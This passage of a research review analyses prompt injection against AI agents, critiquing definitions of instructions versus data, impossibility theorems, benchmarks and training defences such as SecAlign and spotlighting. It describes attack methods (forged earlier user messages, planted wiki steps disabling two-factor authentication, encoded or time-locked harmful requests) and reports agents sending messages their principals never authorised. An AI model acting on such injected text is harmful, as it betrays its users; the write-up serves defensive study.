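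A model that deleted every command from its data would score 100 per cent, although it could not properly translate a letter that contained one. The probes are harmless questions, so a model with a high score may still fail against an attacker who searches for a better phrasing. The researchers acknowledge that the test itself partly causes the low scores for plain prompts, because developers train chat models to do what user messages ask.

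A deeper limitation is that the score measures how well a model keeps to a boundary drawn by the application's designer, who decides which text belongs in which slot. *ASIDE* openly assumes that the designer fixes these roles in advance, as in an email program that always treats emails as data. It does not address assistants that have to work out the roles as they go.

### Form, provenance or authority

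There are three obvious ways to draw the boundary. By form, an instruction is any text phrased as a command or a request. By provenance, it is any text that came from the operator or the user. By authority, it is any text that the principal, meaning the person or company the agent acts for, wants the agent to carry out. They give different answers in everyday cases:

| Case | By form | By provenance | By authority |
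|---|---|---|---|
| The user types "Close the door" and asks for it in French | Instruction | Instruction | Data |
| The user asks the agent to install a program by following its manual | Instruction | Data | Instruction, as far as the installation requires |
| The user asks the agent to deal with a customer's email | Depends on the wording | Data | Instruction, as far as the user would agree |
| A colleague forwards an order from the user's manager | Instruction | Data | Depends on whether the order is real and what the manager may decide |
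| A false review praises a flimsy kettle | Data | Data | Data |

Form is the weakest of the three. It misses requests that contain no command, such as an email stating that the recipient's assistant may send acknowledgements. Text can also have the form of a command and still be data. In Riley Goodside's 2022 translation test of GPT-3, the correct output was an order, in French, to ignore the translation instructions. Software that looks for commands therefore raises false alarms. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) mention NotInject, a test set that measures how often filters object to harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. They also point out that a travel-planning agent should never follow an injection, while a security agent may have good reason to analyse the same text.

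*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) also criticizes detectors that flag whatever looks like an instruction. It proposes checking which instructions the model intends to follow, and counts an attack as successful if any of them come from untrusted data. This solves the translation case, but an agent that follows the installation manual at its user's request would count as the victim of an attack.

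Provenance is attractive in practice because an application usually knows where text came from and can record it in a role tag. But the tag can mislead. A user may paste an article into his message without noticing that its last line, which he didn't write, asks for a search of his email. Skills, which are files of instructions that people publish to teach agents a task, are a harder case because a user who installs one wants the agent to follow it. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the application copies a short description of every installed skill into the system prompt before the user has asked for anything. This puts a stranger's text where the operator's own instructions go, and nothing in the design of skills separates instructions from data.

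Defining instructions by authority gives a sensible answer in all five cases, and OpenAI adopted this definition for its models. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how these models should behave, gives tool output and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

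*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. It defines indirect prompt injection as a case where an agent follows an instruction from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's aim. A recipe's direction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it is legitimate if the user asked for the dish.

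One of Siu and colleagues' own examples conflicts with this definition. A user asks an agent to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page tells the agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet they also accept that paying with that card serves the shopping task, and their formula permits an unauthenticated source to cause any action that serves the task, so it permits this one. They seem right about the card, and the formula seems too loose. The user authorized the agent to follow the recipe page on what to buy but not on how to pay, and testing only whether an action serves the task is too coarse to capture that limit.

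### Tasks that hand authority to data

When users tell an agent to follow a manual, they give the manual some of their authority. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads while working. Many ordinary tasks are like this. For example, a website may prompt the agent to enter a code that the site has just emailed to the user. *RAISED* (2026) uses this example to argue that an agent that ignores every instruction in tool output also fails, because it cannot finish the task.

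Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured how blocking third-party instructions affects an agent's ability to complete its tasks. They noticed that earlier tests rarely contained helpful third-party instructions, so a defence could score well by blocking every instruction from a third party. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life. Each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Combining these tasks with planted attacks gives 560 attack cases.

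An agent based on GPT-4o finished 32 of the 60 tasks without any defence, and attacks on it succeeded 38 per cent of the time. A filter from Protect AI cut the attack success rate to less than 1 per cent, but the agent then finished no tasks. CaMeL, a system that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any data, stopped every attack, but the agent again finished no tasks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions, finished 33 tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9 per cent of the time.

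Agents could do better in practice than these results suggest, because Li and colleagues told them to complete everything without asking the user for confirmation, even if they were in doubt. The 9 per cent figure probably makes SecAlign look more effective than it is, since the attacks used one generic template and did not adapt to the defence. Even so, the pattern supports premise 2 for tasks of this kind. Nobody can sort all the text into instructions and data in advance when the user wants the agent to take directions from pages it has not yet seen. For translating, summarising or scoring CVs, however, a fixed boundary would not block any legitimate work.

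In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use the same email with different user requests to show how much the right response depends on the request. In one example, the contracts department sends a draft and adds that an automated acknowledgement would be fine. The agent should send nothing if the user asked only for a summary of his legal emails, but it should reply if he asked it to confirm receipt of contracts. Because the email is the same in both cases, a filter that reads only the email cannot get both right.

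The models tested were poor at telling the cases apart. Llama 3.3 sent a reply about 97 per cent of the time when the user had asked for one, but also about half the time when the user had asked only for a summary. SecAlign, despite its training against crude injections, replied in more than 85 per cent of the summary cases. Whether these replies were wrong is debatable, since the system prompt allowed the agent to act when company policy supported it, and many users would not mind an acknowledgement. But this does not easily explain why SecAlign replied so much more often than Llama in the summary cases, which suggests that such training does not teach a model whose wishes to follow. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) concludes that defences which judge content can only be effective up to a point, because content alone does not show who issued a command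 or whether they had the right to.

The forwarded order raises a further difficulty, because one message can contain both authorised and unauthorised requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an email from outside the organisation and asks for two things. The agent's principal has authorised one, such as opening a ticket, but not the other, such as confirming a commitment to a supplier. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent, although the scenarios involved no attack. When the principal stated that messages to outsiders needed his approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

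An explicit limit helps, but people rarely spell out everything they have not authorised. A record of past dealings can partly make up for this. In another experiment, a user let an agent act on one sender's requests, and the sender then asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 30 per cent of the time when this was the sender's first request, and 7 per cent of the time after a run of legitimate ones. For GPT-5.4 the rate fell only from 36 to 25 per cent. Copty and colleagues tried giving a detector a structured profile of what each agent is for. They tested how well it sorted legitimate requests from three kinds of improper ones, using 887 examples involving 35 agents. It scored 45 out of 100 with the agent's raw configuration and 79 with the profile. They had built the examples around the same idea of purpose as the profiles, which probably contributed to the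 gain.

Attackers can also exploit delegation, and better separation cannot prevent this. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a method of marking text so that a model treats it as data. The attacks that still succeeded all occurred where the developer had told the model to use the data as instructions, for example by following the steps in a document. In a similar example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user tells an agent to apply the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an intruder has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The user delegated authority to the page because he believed that his IT department had written it. OpenAI wants the model to recognize that the steps make no sense as security advice and to check with the user before doing anything. To do so, the model has to judge the content, which a boundary between instructions and data was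 supposed to make unnecessary.

### Lies that contain no command

Planted text can manipulate an agent without giving it instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the most durable kettle under £40, and a reviewer falsely claims that a flimsy one has lasted him ten years. The agent buys that kettle, as the reviewer wanted, even though all three definitions class the review as data and the agent used it as data.

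*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes attacks that inject data from attacks that inject instructions. It compares an agent's data to the non-executable data in ordinary software, except that the agent still bases its decisions on that data. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions. Some of these injections stay on the user's topic, and some change only a detail, such as the recipient or amount of a payment. Injections on the user's topic are hard to filter because they resemble the content of the task.

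Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

The same researchers had one model write emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure. The user had asked for nothing that involved sending email, so an attack counted as successful if the assistant sent one. Revised emails succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for the originals. The attacker most often invented an earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as the user's. Attacks restricted to persuasion, without invented quotations or agreements, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time against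 GPT-5.2, but that figure overstates the effect of persuasion alone because the attacker sometimes broke the restriction.

It helps to divide these failures by considering a hypothetical human assistant who always knows who is speaking. She detects any message forged in her employer's name, and she recognises a seller who reviews his own kettles under invented names. She has the "genuine role perception" that Ye and colleagues want for language models, and most of the emails in that experiment would not work on her.

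A customer can still lie to her, even when she correctly identifies him as a customer. Suppose he writes that his parcel never arrived and asks for his money back. Her employer has told her to refund lost parcels, but honest customers write the same email, so she can't refuse every claim without wronging them, and refunding every claim would mean paying liars too. She can ask the courier for proof of delivery and refer large claims to her employer. These checks catch some lies, but they take time, and she will still have to decide some claims before anyone can check them.

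Given the thought experiment, the meaning of the claim that nobody can ever eliminate prompt injection depends on how the term is defined. If it includes being deceived by false information, the claim is almost certainly true, but it is equally true of people and of any machine that relies on what others tell it, and a shared channel has little to do with it. The shared-channel argument is specific to language models only if prompt injection means that text from a party without authority acts as an instruction.

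The two kinds of attack also differ in what an attacker can gain. An attacker who can lie to the agent but not instruct it can influence only the choices that the task leaves open. A false review may change which kettle the agent buys, but it does not make the agent search the user's email. This limit protects users less when they delegate more decisions. An agent allowed to spend a company's money on whatever suppliers recommend could lose a great deal of it without mistaking data for an instruction.

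## Attempts to prove that perfect prevention is impossible

Premise 3 of the shared-channel argument needs a proof that training always misses some of the endless ways to phrase hostile text. The most direct attempt at such a proof is Pant, Lohani and Kumar's *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026). They describe their result as, to their knowledge, the first impossibility theorem specific to prompt injection.

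### Semantic-Faithful Control

Pant and colleagues describe a language model as two functions applied one after the other. The first turns each token into a vector, which is the same whoever wrote the token. The second takes the sequence of vectors and assigns a probability to every action the model can take. The input is a trusted text s from the application's developer, followed by an untrusted text u.

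Some actions matter more for security than others. Pant and colleagues single out refusing a request, authorising a tool, choosing which policy applies, and writing to memory. Let C(s, u) stand for the probabilities of these actions. The model has what they call Semantic-Faithful Control if, for every trusted text s,

C(s, u) = C(s, u′) whenever u and u′ mean the same

Untrusted text may therefore affect these decisions only through its meaning, not through its wording or encoding. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request, but it must be equally likely to refuse the same request written in a coded alphabet or followed by meaningless characters.

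A model can have Semantic-Faithful Control without resisting prompt injection. One that obeyed every command on every web page, however phrased, would have the property perfectly. A model could also ignore every injected command and still lack it, perhaps because it failed to read a harmless request in an unusual encoding and so didn't call the right tool. The definition also requires exact equality, so a refusal probability that moves from 99.98 to 99.99 per cent counts as a violation. Pant and colleagues call the property a minimal requirement for agents, and it is reasonable to want it. But a proof that no model can guarantee it is weaker support than they suggest for their conclusion that "perfect prompt-injection prevention is impossible" in such models.

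### Recovering provenance from vectors

The proof begins by asking how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's vectors. Let P be the probability distribution of vectors that come from trusted text, and Q the distribution of those that come from untrusted text. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

where the sum runs over all possible vectors z. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no vector can come from both. When the two sources are equally likely, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

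error = (1 − TV) / 2

At a distance of 0, the guesser is wrong half the time. At 0.9 the error rate is 5 per cent, and at 0.999 it is 0.05 per cent. It reaches zero only at a distance of 1.

An error of one in 2,000 would be excellent against text chosen at random, but an attacker looks for the texts that cause it. Pant and colleagues therefore add a version in which the attacker picks the untrusted text within a fixed budget. They expect the error to approach one half as the budget grows, but say they have not proved this.

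Before the first layer of the model, the two distributions certainly overlap, because the word "the" has the same vector in a system prompt as in an email. Using the tokenizers of three model families, Pant and colleagues found that 62 to 82 per cent of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in 50,000 user messages. But no sensible defence would judge a word in isolation, and in later layers each vector also contains information about the surrounding text, including the role tags. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions also overlap in those layers, arguing that a model that separated them completely could not process a user's text in the same space as its instructions.

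That reason is weak, because one part of a vector can record where a word came from while another part records what it means. They also treat role tags as forgeable, which is wrong for an application that disables the reserved tokens in outside text. In such an application, a word on a web page always has a different history from the same word in a system prompt, so the two vectors will almost always differ at least slightly. The total variation distance might then be exactly 1. The model could still fail to use such small differences, and rounding could erase them. Pant and colleagues are right that compressing a model's vectors can never increase the distance.

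To support their assumption, they measured hidden states, the vectors inside the model, in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the vectors over each of 300 texts from system prompts and 300 from user messages, then compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy. The discrepancy was 0.61 at layer 0, rose to 0.91 at layer 8, and fell to 0.76 at layer 31, the last layer. They conclude that the model partly separates the two kinds of text in its early layers, then loses some of that separation in the layers where it makes its decisions.

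However, this statistic cannot establish that the distributions overlap. Two distributions with no vector in common can have a discrepancy close to 0 if their vectors lie near each other, so one cannot infer the total variation distance from the figures. The two groups also differ in subject and style, and some of the measured separation may reflect those differences rather than who had authority.

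### From attention to the theorem

The next step of the proof concerns attention. At the position where the model makes a decision, the weighted mix of information has two parts:

z = (sum of aⱼvⱼ over trusted positions) + (sum of aⱼvⱼ over untrusted positions)

Attention weights are never zero, so Pant and colleagues conclude that untrusted text enters the computation behind every security decision. This is true of ordinary chat models, and Pant and colleagues add that a model without a path for such text could not respond to its user at all. But text can enter a computation without changing the result, because later layers may cancel or discard its contribution.

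Pant and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B a system prompt for a financial service with strict rules about what to refuse. They then combined an ordinary question about investments with five kinds of injection, such as a forged message from an administrator. Both models refused all five. The replies changed in length, tone and wording, which Pant and colleagues take as evidence that the injections reached the relevant part of the computation. They accept that these changes do not violate Semantic-Faithful Control, because the decision to refuse stayed the same. The definition would have allowed the replies to differ anyway, because the injections added new requests and the resulting texts did not mean the same as the original question.

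The next step of the proof concerns training. Any untrusted text has a vast number of equivalents, including paraphrases, translations and odd encodings, and training covers only a finite set of them. Pant and colleagues choose a text outside that set and observe that its vectors differ from those of every training example. Unless the architecture forces the model to treat equivalent texts alike, the training examples do not determine what the model will do with this one. They call this the finite-coverage lemma.

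They conclude from these steps that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control for all inputs. The theorem does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders joined by a restricted interface, use attention that blocks the path from untrusted text to security decisions, or leave those decisions to outside software.

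### No guarantee and certain failure

The last step of the proof goes from the claim that a defence "cannot guarantee" equal treatment of two equivalent texts to the claim that equal treatment "fails" on them. This does not follow, because the lemma does not rule out that training has produced a model that treats all equivalent texts alike. It shows only that success on a finite set of examples would not prove this. Someone might still prove it by analysing the finished model, although "having the same meaning" would be hard to define precisely enough for such a proof.

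The lemma also has little to do with a shared channel. For example, a network that reads a customer's email and decides whether to grant a refund has no instructions in its input, because its developers trained it for this one task. The lemma still applies, because customers can word the same claim in endless ways and training covers only some of them. It would also apply to a model with separate inputs for instructions and data, provided that a trained component read the data and influenced the decision.

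Pant and colleagues overlook this when they cite ASIDE as an example of the separation their result calls for. ASIDE gives data tokens different vectors from instruction tokens, and an unforgeable mark like this would make provenance recoverable. But attention still mixes the marked vectors with the others, and only training determines what the model does with the mark. By their own lemma, training provides no guarantee.

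The shared channel does make one difference, which is that a designer can't cut the path from the data to a particular decision and has to rely on whatever training produced. If instructions and data travelled separately, cutting that path would be a single rule that covered every possible input. The best defence of the theorem is that, in security, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that a system is safe, and Pant and colleagues show that passing tests cannot meet that burden for an ordinary language model. Researchers have also found meaningless strings of characters that make several trained models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, but these experiments are evidence about existing models and cannot show that every future model must have such gaps.

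Pant and colleagues claim less in their discussion than the wording of the proof implies. They say that defences differ in value and that the theorem rules out only "provable completeness". They advise organisations to assume that injection will happen, combine several imperfect defences, and limit the damage an attack can do.

### Limits on alignment, censorship and filters

Several researchers had already published impossibility results about controlling language models, mostly with jailbreaks in mind. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. The ill-behaved part has a weight α, which may be tiny but is greater than zero. Each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the ill-behaved part raises its weight, much as a detective grows more confident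 in a theory with each clue that fits. They prove that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved part. Here β measures how strongly a typical sentence favours one part over the other. They estimated that it lay between 5 and 20 for the models they studied.

Because the formula depends on the logarithm of α, a very small α gives little protection. If α is one in a billion, ε is 0.01 and β is 5, the formula gives a little over five sentences. Making the ill-behaved part another billion times rarer adds about four more. A prompt that encourages good behaviour also gives limited protection, because the attacker can compensate with a text whose length grows in proportion to that prompt. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. In their test on Llama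 2 13B, about three sentences were enough to shift the model's behaviour, in line with the theory. However, they could not extract the model's ill-behaved part, so they trained a second model to stand in for it.

The theorem does not distinguish trusted from untrusted text, so it does not assume a shared channel. It does assume that the model treats the attacker's sentences as evidence of how its own reply will sound. A model that kept track of who was speaking might not do this, and could reply politely to a rude message. In such a model, β would be close to zero for the user's sentences, and the theorem would no longer guarantee a successful attack.

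In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider programs that check text for forbidden meaning. They first apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. Their second argument does not need unlimited memory. If a user can get a model to encode its answer and knows how to decode it, any harmless-looking output might encode a forbidden text. A censor that must block a text in every form the user could decode, but does not know which codes the user knows, has to block everything or allow everything.

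This standard is extremely strict. A code could turn "happy birthday" into instructions for a weapon, but a code invented only for that purpose would already contain the instructions. The practical threat comes from general-purpose ciphers, whose short keys contain no such information. A censor could avoid the problem by allowing only replies from an approved list, but this would make the model much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues also show that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something forbidden. None of these difficulties depends on a shared channel, since a prison censor who reads letters faces them too when the writer knows a cipher.

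*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. If such puzzles exist, as cryptographers believe, no filter of this kind can tell these prompts from harmless ones.

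The proof applies to a model built for the purpose, and the researchers accept that its behaviour may look contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Another of their theorems shows that a filter checking a model's output can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, but this proof also requires a specially constructed standard of harm. The theorems depend on a gap in computing power or a harm that is hard to recognise. They do not address whether instructions and data share a path, and they do not cover filters that can inspect the model's internal workings.

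### Theorems from 2026

Pant and colleagues prove that prevention is not guaranteed, whereas *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that it must fail under stated conditions. The proof concerns wrappers, which are functions that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. No wrapper can at once leave every safe prompt unchanged, rewrite similar prompts in similar ways, and make every result safe. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theory.

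For example, all prompts could be placed on a line from 0 to 1 in order of danger, with everything below 0.5 counted as safe. The wrapper leaves safe prompts such as 0.49 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it can't make sudden jumps, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, although 0.5 is not below the limit. This guaranteed failure is a single prompt on the boundary, and an operator could deal with it by setting the limit a little lower. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that a whole region stays unsafe if danger rises steeply enough beyond the boundary.

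The assumption that rules out jumps is the doubtful one, because text consists of separate tokens, with no continuous path from one prompt to another. A filter that refuses a prompt makes the kind of jump that the theorem excludes. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover such filters. The result also does not cover better training, new architectures or checks on output, and it does not depend on instructions and data sharing a channel.

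Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a shorter argument that failure is certain. They consider two situations that look identical to an agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, an action is right, and in the other, an attacker has made it look right. Because the agent cannot tell them apart, it acts with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly holds back in the legitimate case with probability 1 − p. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more.

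This theorem is sound, but it applies only if such a pair of situations exists. One reliable check that tells them apart, such as a call to the person who supposedly gave approval, removes the problem. As with the customer who claims that his parcel never arrived, the difficulty comes from missing information, not from the design of language models.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend an older kind of argument, based on Rice's theorem, to agents. They show that no algorithm can predict, for every agent that combines a language model with a general-purpose computer, whether it will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, prediction is possible in principle but can take an impractical amount of computation. Because the result is about all such agents, it doesn't rule out proofs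 about particular ones, especially those designed to be easy to check.

Researchers have proved such positive results. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers an agent that permanently loses access to every tool an injection could misuse as soon as it reads untrusted text. Isabelle, another proof checker, verified that this stops the attacks the theorem covers, whatever the model does. The proof covers injections that trigger a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. It excludes, among other things, a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret. Another drawback is that the agent can't use those tools for anything that comes up after it starts reading.

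### Useful bounds on risk

The theorem of Pant and colleagues holds whether a model fails on one hostile text in ten or one in a billion billion. An operator deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know which rate is closer to the truth and how much damage a failure would do.

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) accepts that defences inside the model can't be perfect and treats actions and text separately. In his system, ordinary software decides what the model may do based on where each input came from, and he proves that untrusted text cannot change those decisions. The proof assumes that the software labels every source correctly. He has only measurements for the model's written answers. His defences raised the share of injections that failed to affect the answer from 27 to 94 per cent. Against attackers who adapted to the defences, the share was 87 per cent,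 but with only 30 scenarios for each type of attacker, the true figure could plausibly be between 70 and 95 per cent. Successful attacks made the model answer in the wrong language or write a haiku, but caused no unauthorised action.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) tries to calculate an upper bound on the risk that an agent carries out a forbidden action. It multiplies the risk that the model proposes such an action by the share of these proposals that a separate checker misses. If the model proposes a forbidden action in at most 2 per cent of cases and the checker misses at most 5 per cent of those proposals, the agent carries one out in at most 0.1 per cent of cases. The calculation is correct only if both limits hold for attacks designed to beat the model and the checker together.

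*CausalArmor* (2026) derives a bound that shrinks exponentially as the model's preference for the right action grows. The bound assumes that the model prefers that action in harmless contexts and that cleaning suspicious passages removes the attacker's influence. An adaptive attacker would target the second assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) derives a similar guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt to break jailbreaks. This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − ε rather than with certainty, and it relies on a curve fitted to the success rates of attacks already tried.

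Cryptography shows what a better bound could look like. A thief could guess a 128-bit key, but one random guess has only a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. According to Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), early designers in modern cryptography often relied on informal reasoning and considered a method secure until someone broke it. The field later adopted precise definitions and proofs that a system is secure if certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Those assumptions remain unproven, but many systems share them, so mathematicians can concentrate on testing them. The bounds for language models rest instead on how one model or defence performs against the attacks in a particular test, and an attacker can change both the wording and the method afterwards.

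## How far training teaches models to respect the source of text

Proofs about what training cannot guarantee don't show how well it works in practice. Since 2024, developers have trained models to give outside text less authority, though the models still receive everything as one sequence. If this training works well enough, premise 1 of the shared-channel argument stays true but matters less, because models can respect the boundary between instructions and data nearly all the time even though nothing enforces it. An attacker can still search for a phrasing that works (premise 4), but the danger then depends on how long the search takes.

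### Marking and ranking text

The simplest method, spotlighting, needs no training. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The application alters outside text before the model reads it, and the system prompt explains the alteration. The mildest version puts a delimiter before and after the text. A stronger one, datamarking, replaces every space with an unusual character. A third converts the whole text into an encoding that a capable model can still read. Spotlighting cut the success rate of the attacks the team tried on OpenAI's GPT models from more than 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent. It had little effect on ordinary tasks, although weaker models struggled with encoded text.

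A role tag appears once, perhaps thousands of tokens before the sentence that matters. Datamarking compensates for this by repeating the signal at every word. But only the system prompt explains what the marks mean, and the model follows that explanation no more reliably than it follows other instructions.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to rank system prompts above user messages and user messages above tool output. To create training examples in which instructions agree, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to satisfy all of them. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The method made GPT-3.5 up to 63 per cent more robust on some tests, and it helped against kinds of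 attack that were not in the training. For web pages and tool results, they assumed that every instruction conflicts, which avoids the hard case of a user who wants the agent to follow a manual.

Later work found that models can do well in such training without learning what the tags mean. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. They also cite a study of models fine-tuned on examples that always paired each role with the same kind of task. Those models learned shortcuts, such as relying on the text's position. If trusted text always comes first in training, a model can do just as well by trusting whatever comes first, but this shortcut fails when an attacker's text comes first.

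### Training objectives

StruQ and SecAlign, two methods from overlapping groups of researchers led by Sizhe Chen, train a model specifically on injections. StruQ (2024) has a front end that puts instructions and data in separate slots, marked with reserved tokens, and strips any imitation of those tokens from the data. The model then trains on examples in which an instruction x has been added to the data d, while the real task is s. For each example, training reduces the loss

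L = −log p(y | s, d + x)

where y is a good answer to s alone and p is the probability the model gives it. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce y, and it grows as y becomes less likely.

SecAlign (2025) adds an example of what not to do. Each training item has a good answer y⁺, which responds to s, and a bad answer y⁻, which responds to the injection x. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities before this training. For either answer y, define

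r(y) = log [ p(y | s, d + x) / p₀(y | s, d + x) ]

which measures how much more likely the answer has become. The loss is

L = −log σ( β [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Initially, both values of r are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model favours the good answer more strongly over the bad one. The constant β sets how much the model must change to reach a given loss. With β at 0.1, the loss reaches 0.05 when r(y⁺) exceeds r(y⁻) by about 30, which means that the odds of the good answer over the bad one have risen by a factor of about 10¹³. StruQ's training can stop once the good answer is likely, but SecAlign's keeps lowering the probability of the bad one.

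StruQ and SecAlign stopped nearly all simple handwritten injections in their developers' tests. Attacks that used the model's weights to search for an effective string still often succeeded against StruQ. SecAlign's developers reported that attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, even when they were far more sophisticated than those used in its training.

These losses are averages over examples that the trainers prepared in advance. Adversarial training looks for the worst case instead. If θ stands for the model's weights, the aim is to find

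the θ that minimises E [ maxₓ L(θ; s, d, x) ]

Nobody can compute the maximum over all possible injections, so trainers use the strongest attacks they can find instead. OpenAI finds them with GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks. This training covers only the attacks GPT-Red has found and those the model can generalise to from them.

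### What role probes measure

A model may resist an injection because it represents the text as tool output and so gives it no authority, whatever the wording. Or it may have learned, for example, that requests to upload a password file are usually attacks. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorisation. Both can produce the same test score, but role perception would carry over to new attacks and attack memorisation might not.

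To tell them apart, they built role probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state at one token and estimates which of five roles the token belongs to: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, or tool output. For each model, they trained the probe on 1,250 passages of ordinary web text, wrapping every passage in each of the five tags in turn. Since the words were identical, only the effect of the tag could help the probe. In real conversations, user messages tend to contain questions and reasoning tends to be deliberative, so a probe trained on them could have learned style and ignored the tags.

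They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the average probability the probe assigned to text being reasoning was 85 per cent for the model's reasoning, 3 per cent for the user's text and 5 per cent for the model's answers. The figure for the reasoning was 83 per cent when the researchers removed all the tags, and 85 per cent when they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags. In the latter case, the probe assigned only a 2 per cent probability to the reasoning having come from the user. The probe responded to the style of the text, even though it had been trained only on the effect of tags and never on conversations.

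The result was similar for user messages in 200 real conversations across four models. Text in the style of a user kept a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text even under tool tags, and its probability of being tool output never exceeded 20 per cent. Tokens also registered less as system text the further they were from the start of the context, and inserting system tags did not change this. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains why long system prompts lose their influence on a model.

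The researchers also tested whether the measurement predicts behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a secret file to an outsider, they kept the command the same but varied the surrounding text, such as what it said about the command's source. The probe measured how strongly the command registered as user text. The theft succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest values and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. The paper's own attack, which imitates a model's reasoning, lost most of its effectiveness when the researchers kept its argument but removed the characteristic style.

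### Other explanations of the probe results

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the vectors inside the model. A linear probe cannot establish this. The probe reads one direction in the hidden state for each role, and in these models that direction responds to both tags and style. Another direction could still record the true tag. A second probe, trained on text whose style and tag disagree, could test whether the tag is recoverable. The models' behaviour also suggests that they use more information than the first probe measures. In their earlier test with a web page, all but one of the models ignored nearly every plain command forged in the user's name, although user-style text under tool tags mostly registers as coming from the user. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memorised attack patterns, and they cite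 a finding that models often detect injections by shallow cues such as particular words, but a model that used a second record of the source would also ignore the forged commands.

The link between the probe reading and successful theft may also have another explanation. Wording that makes a command look more like the user's may separately make it more persuasive, which would affect both the probe reading and the attack's success. The relationship held even among attempts that named the same source, which weakens this objection but does not rule it out. Changing the hidden state directly, while leaving the text unchanged, would be a cleaner test of cause.

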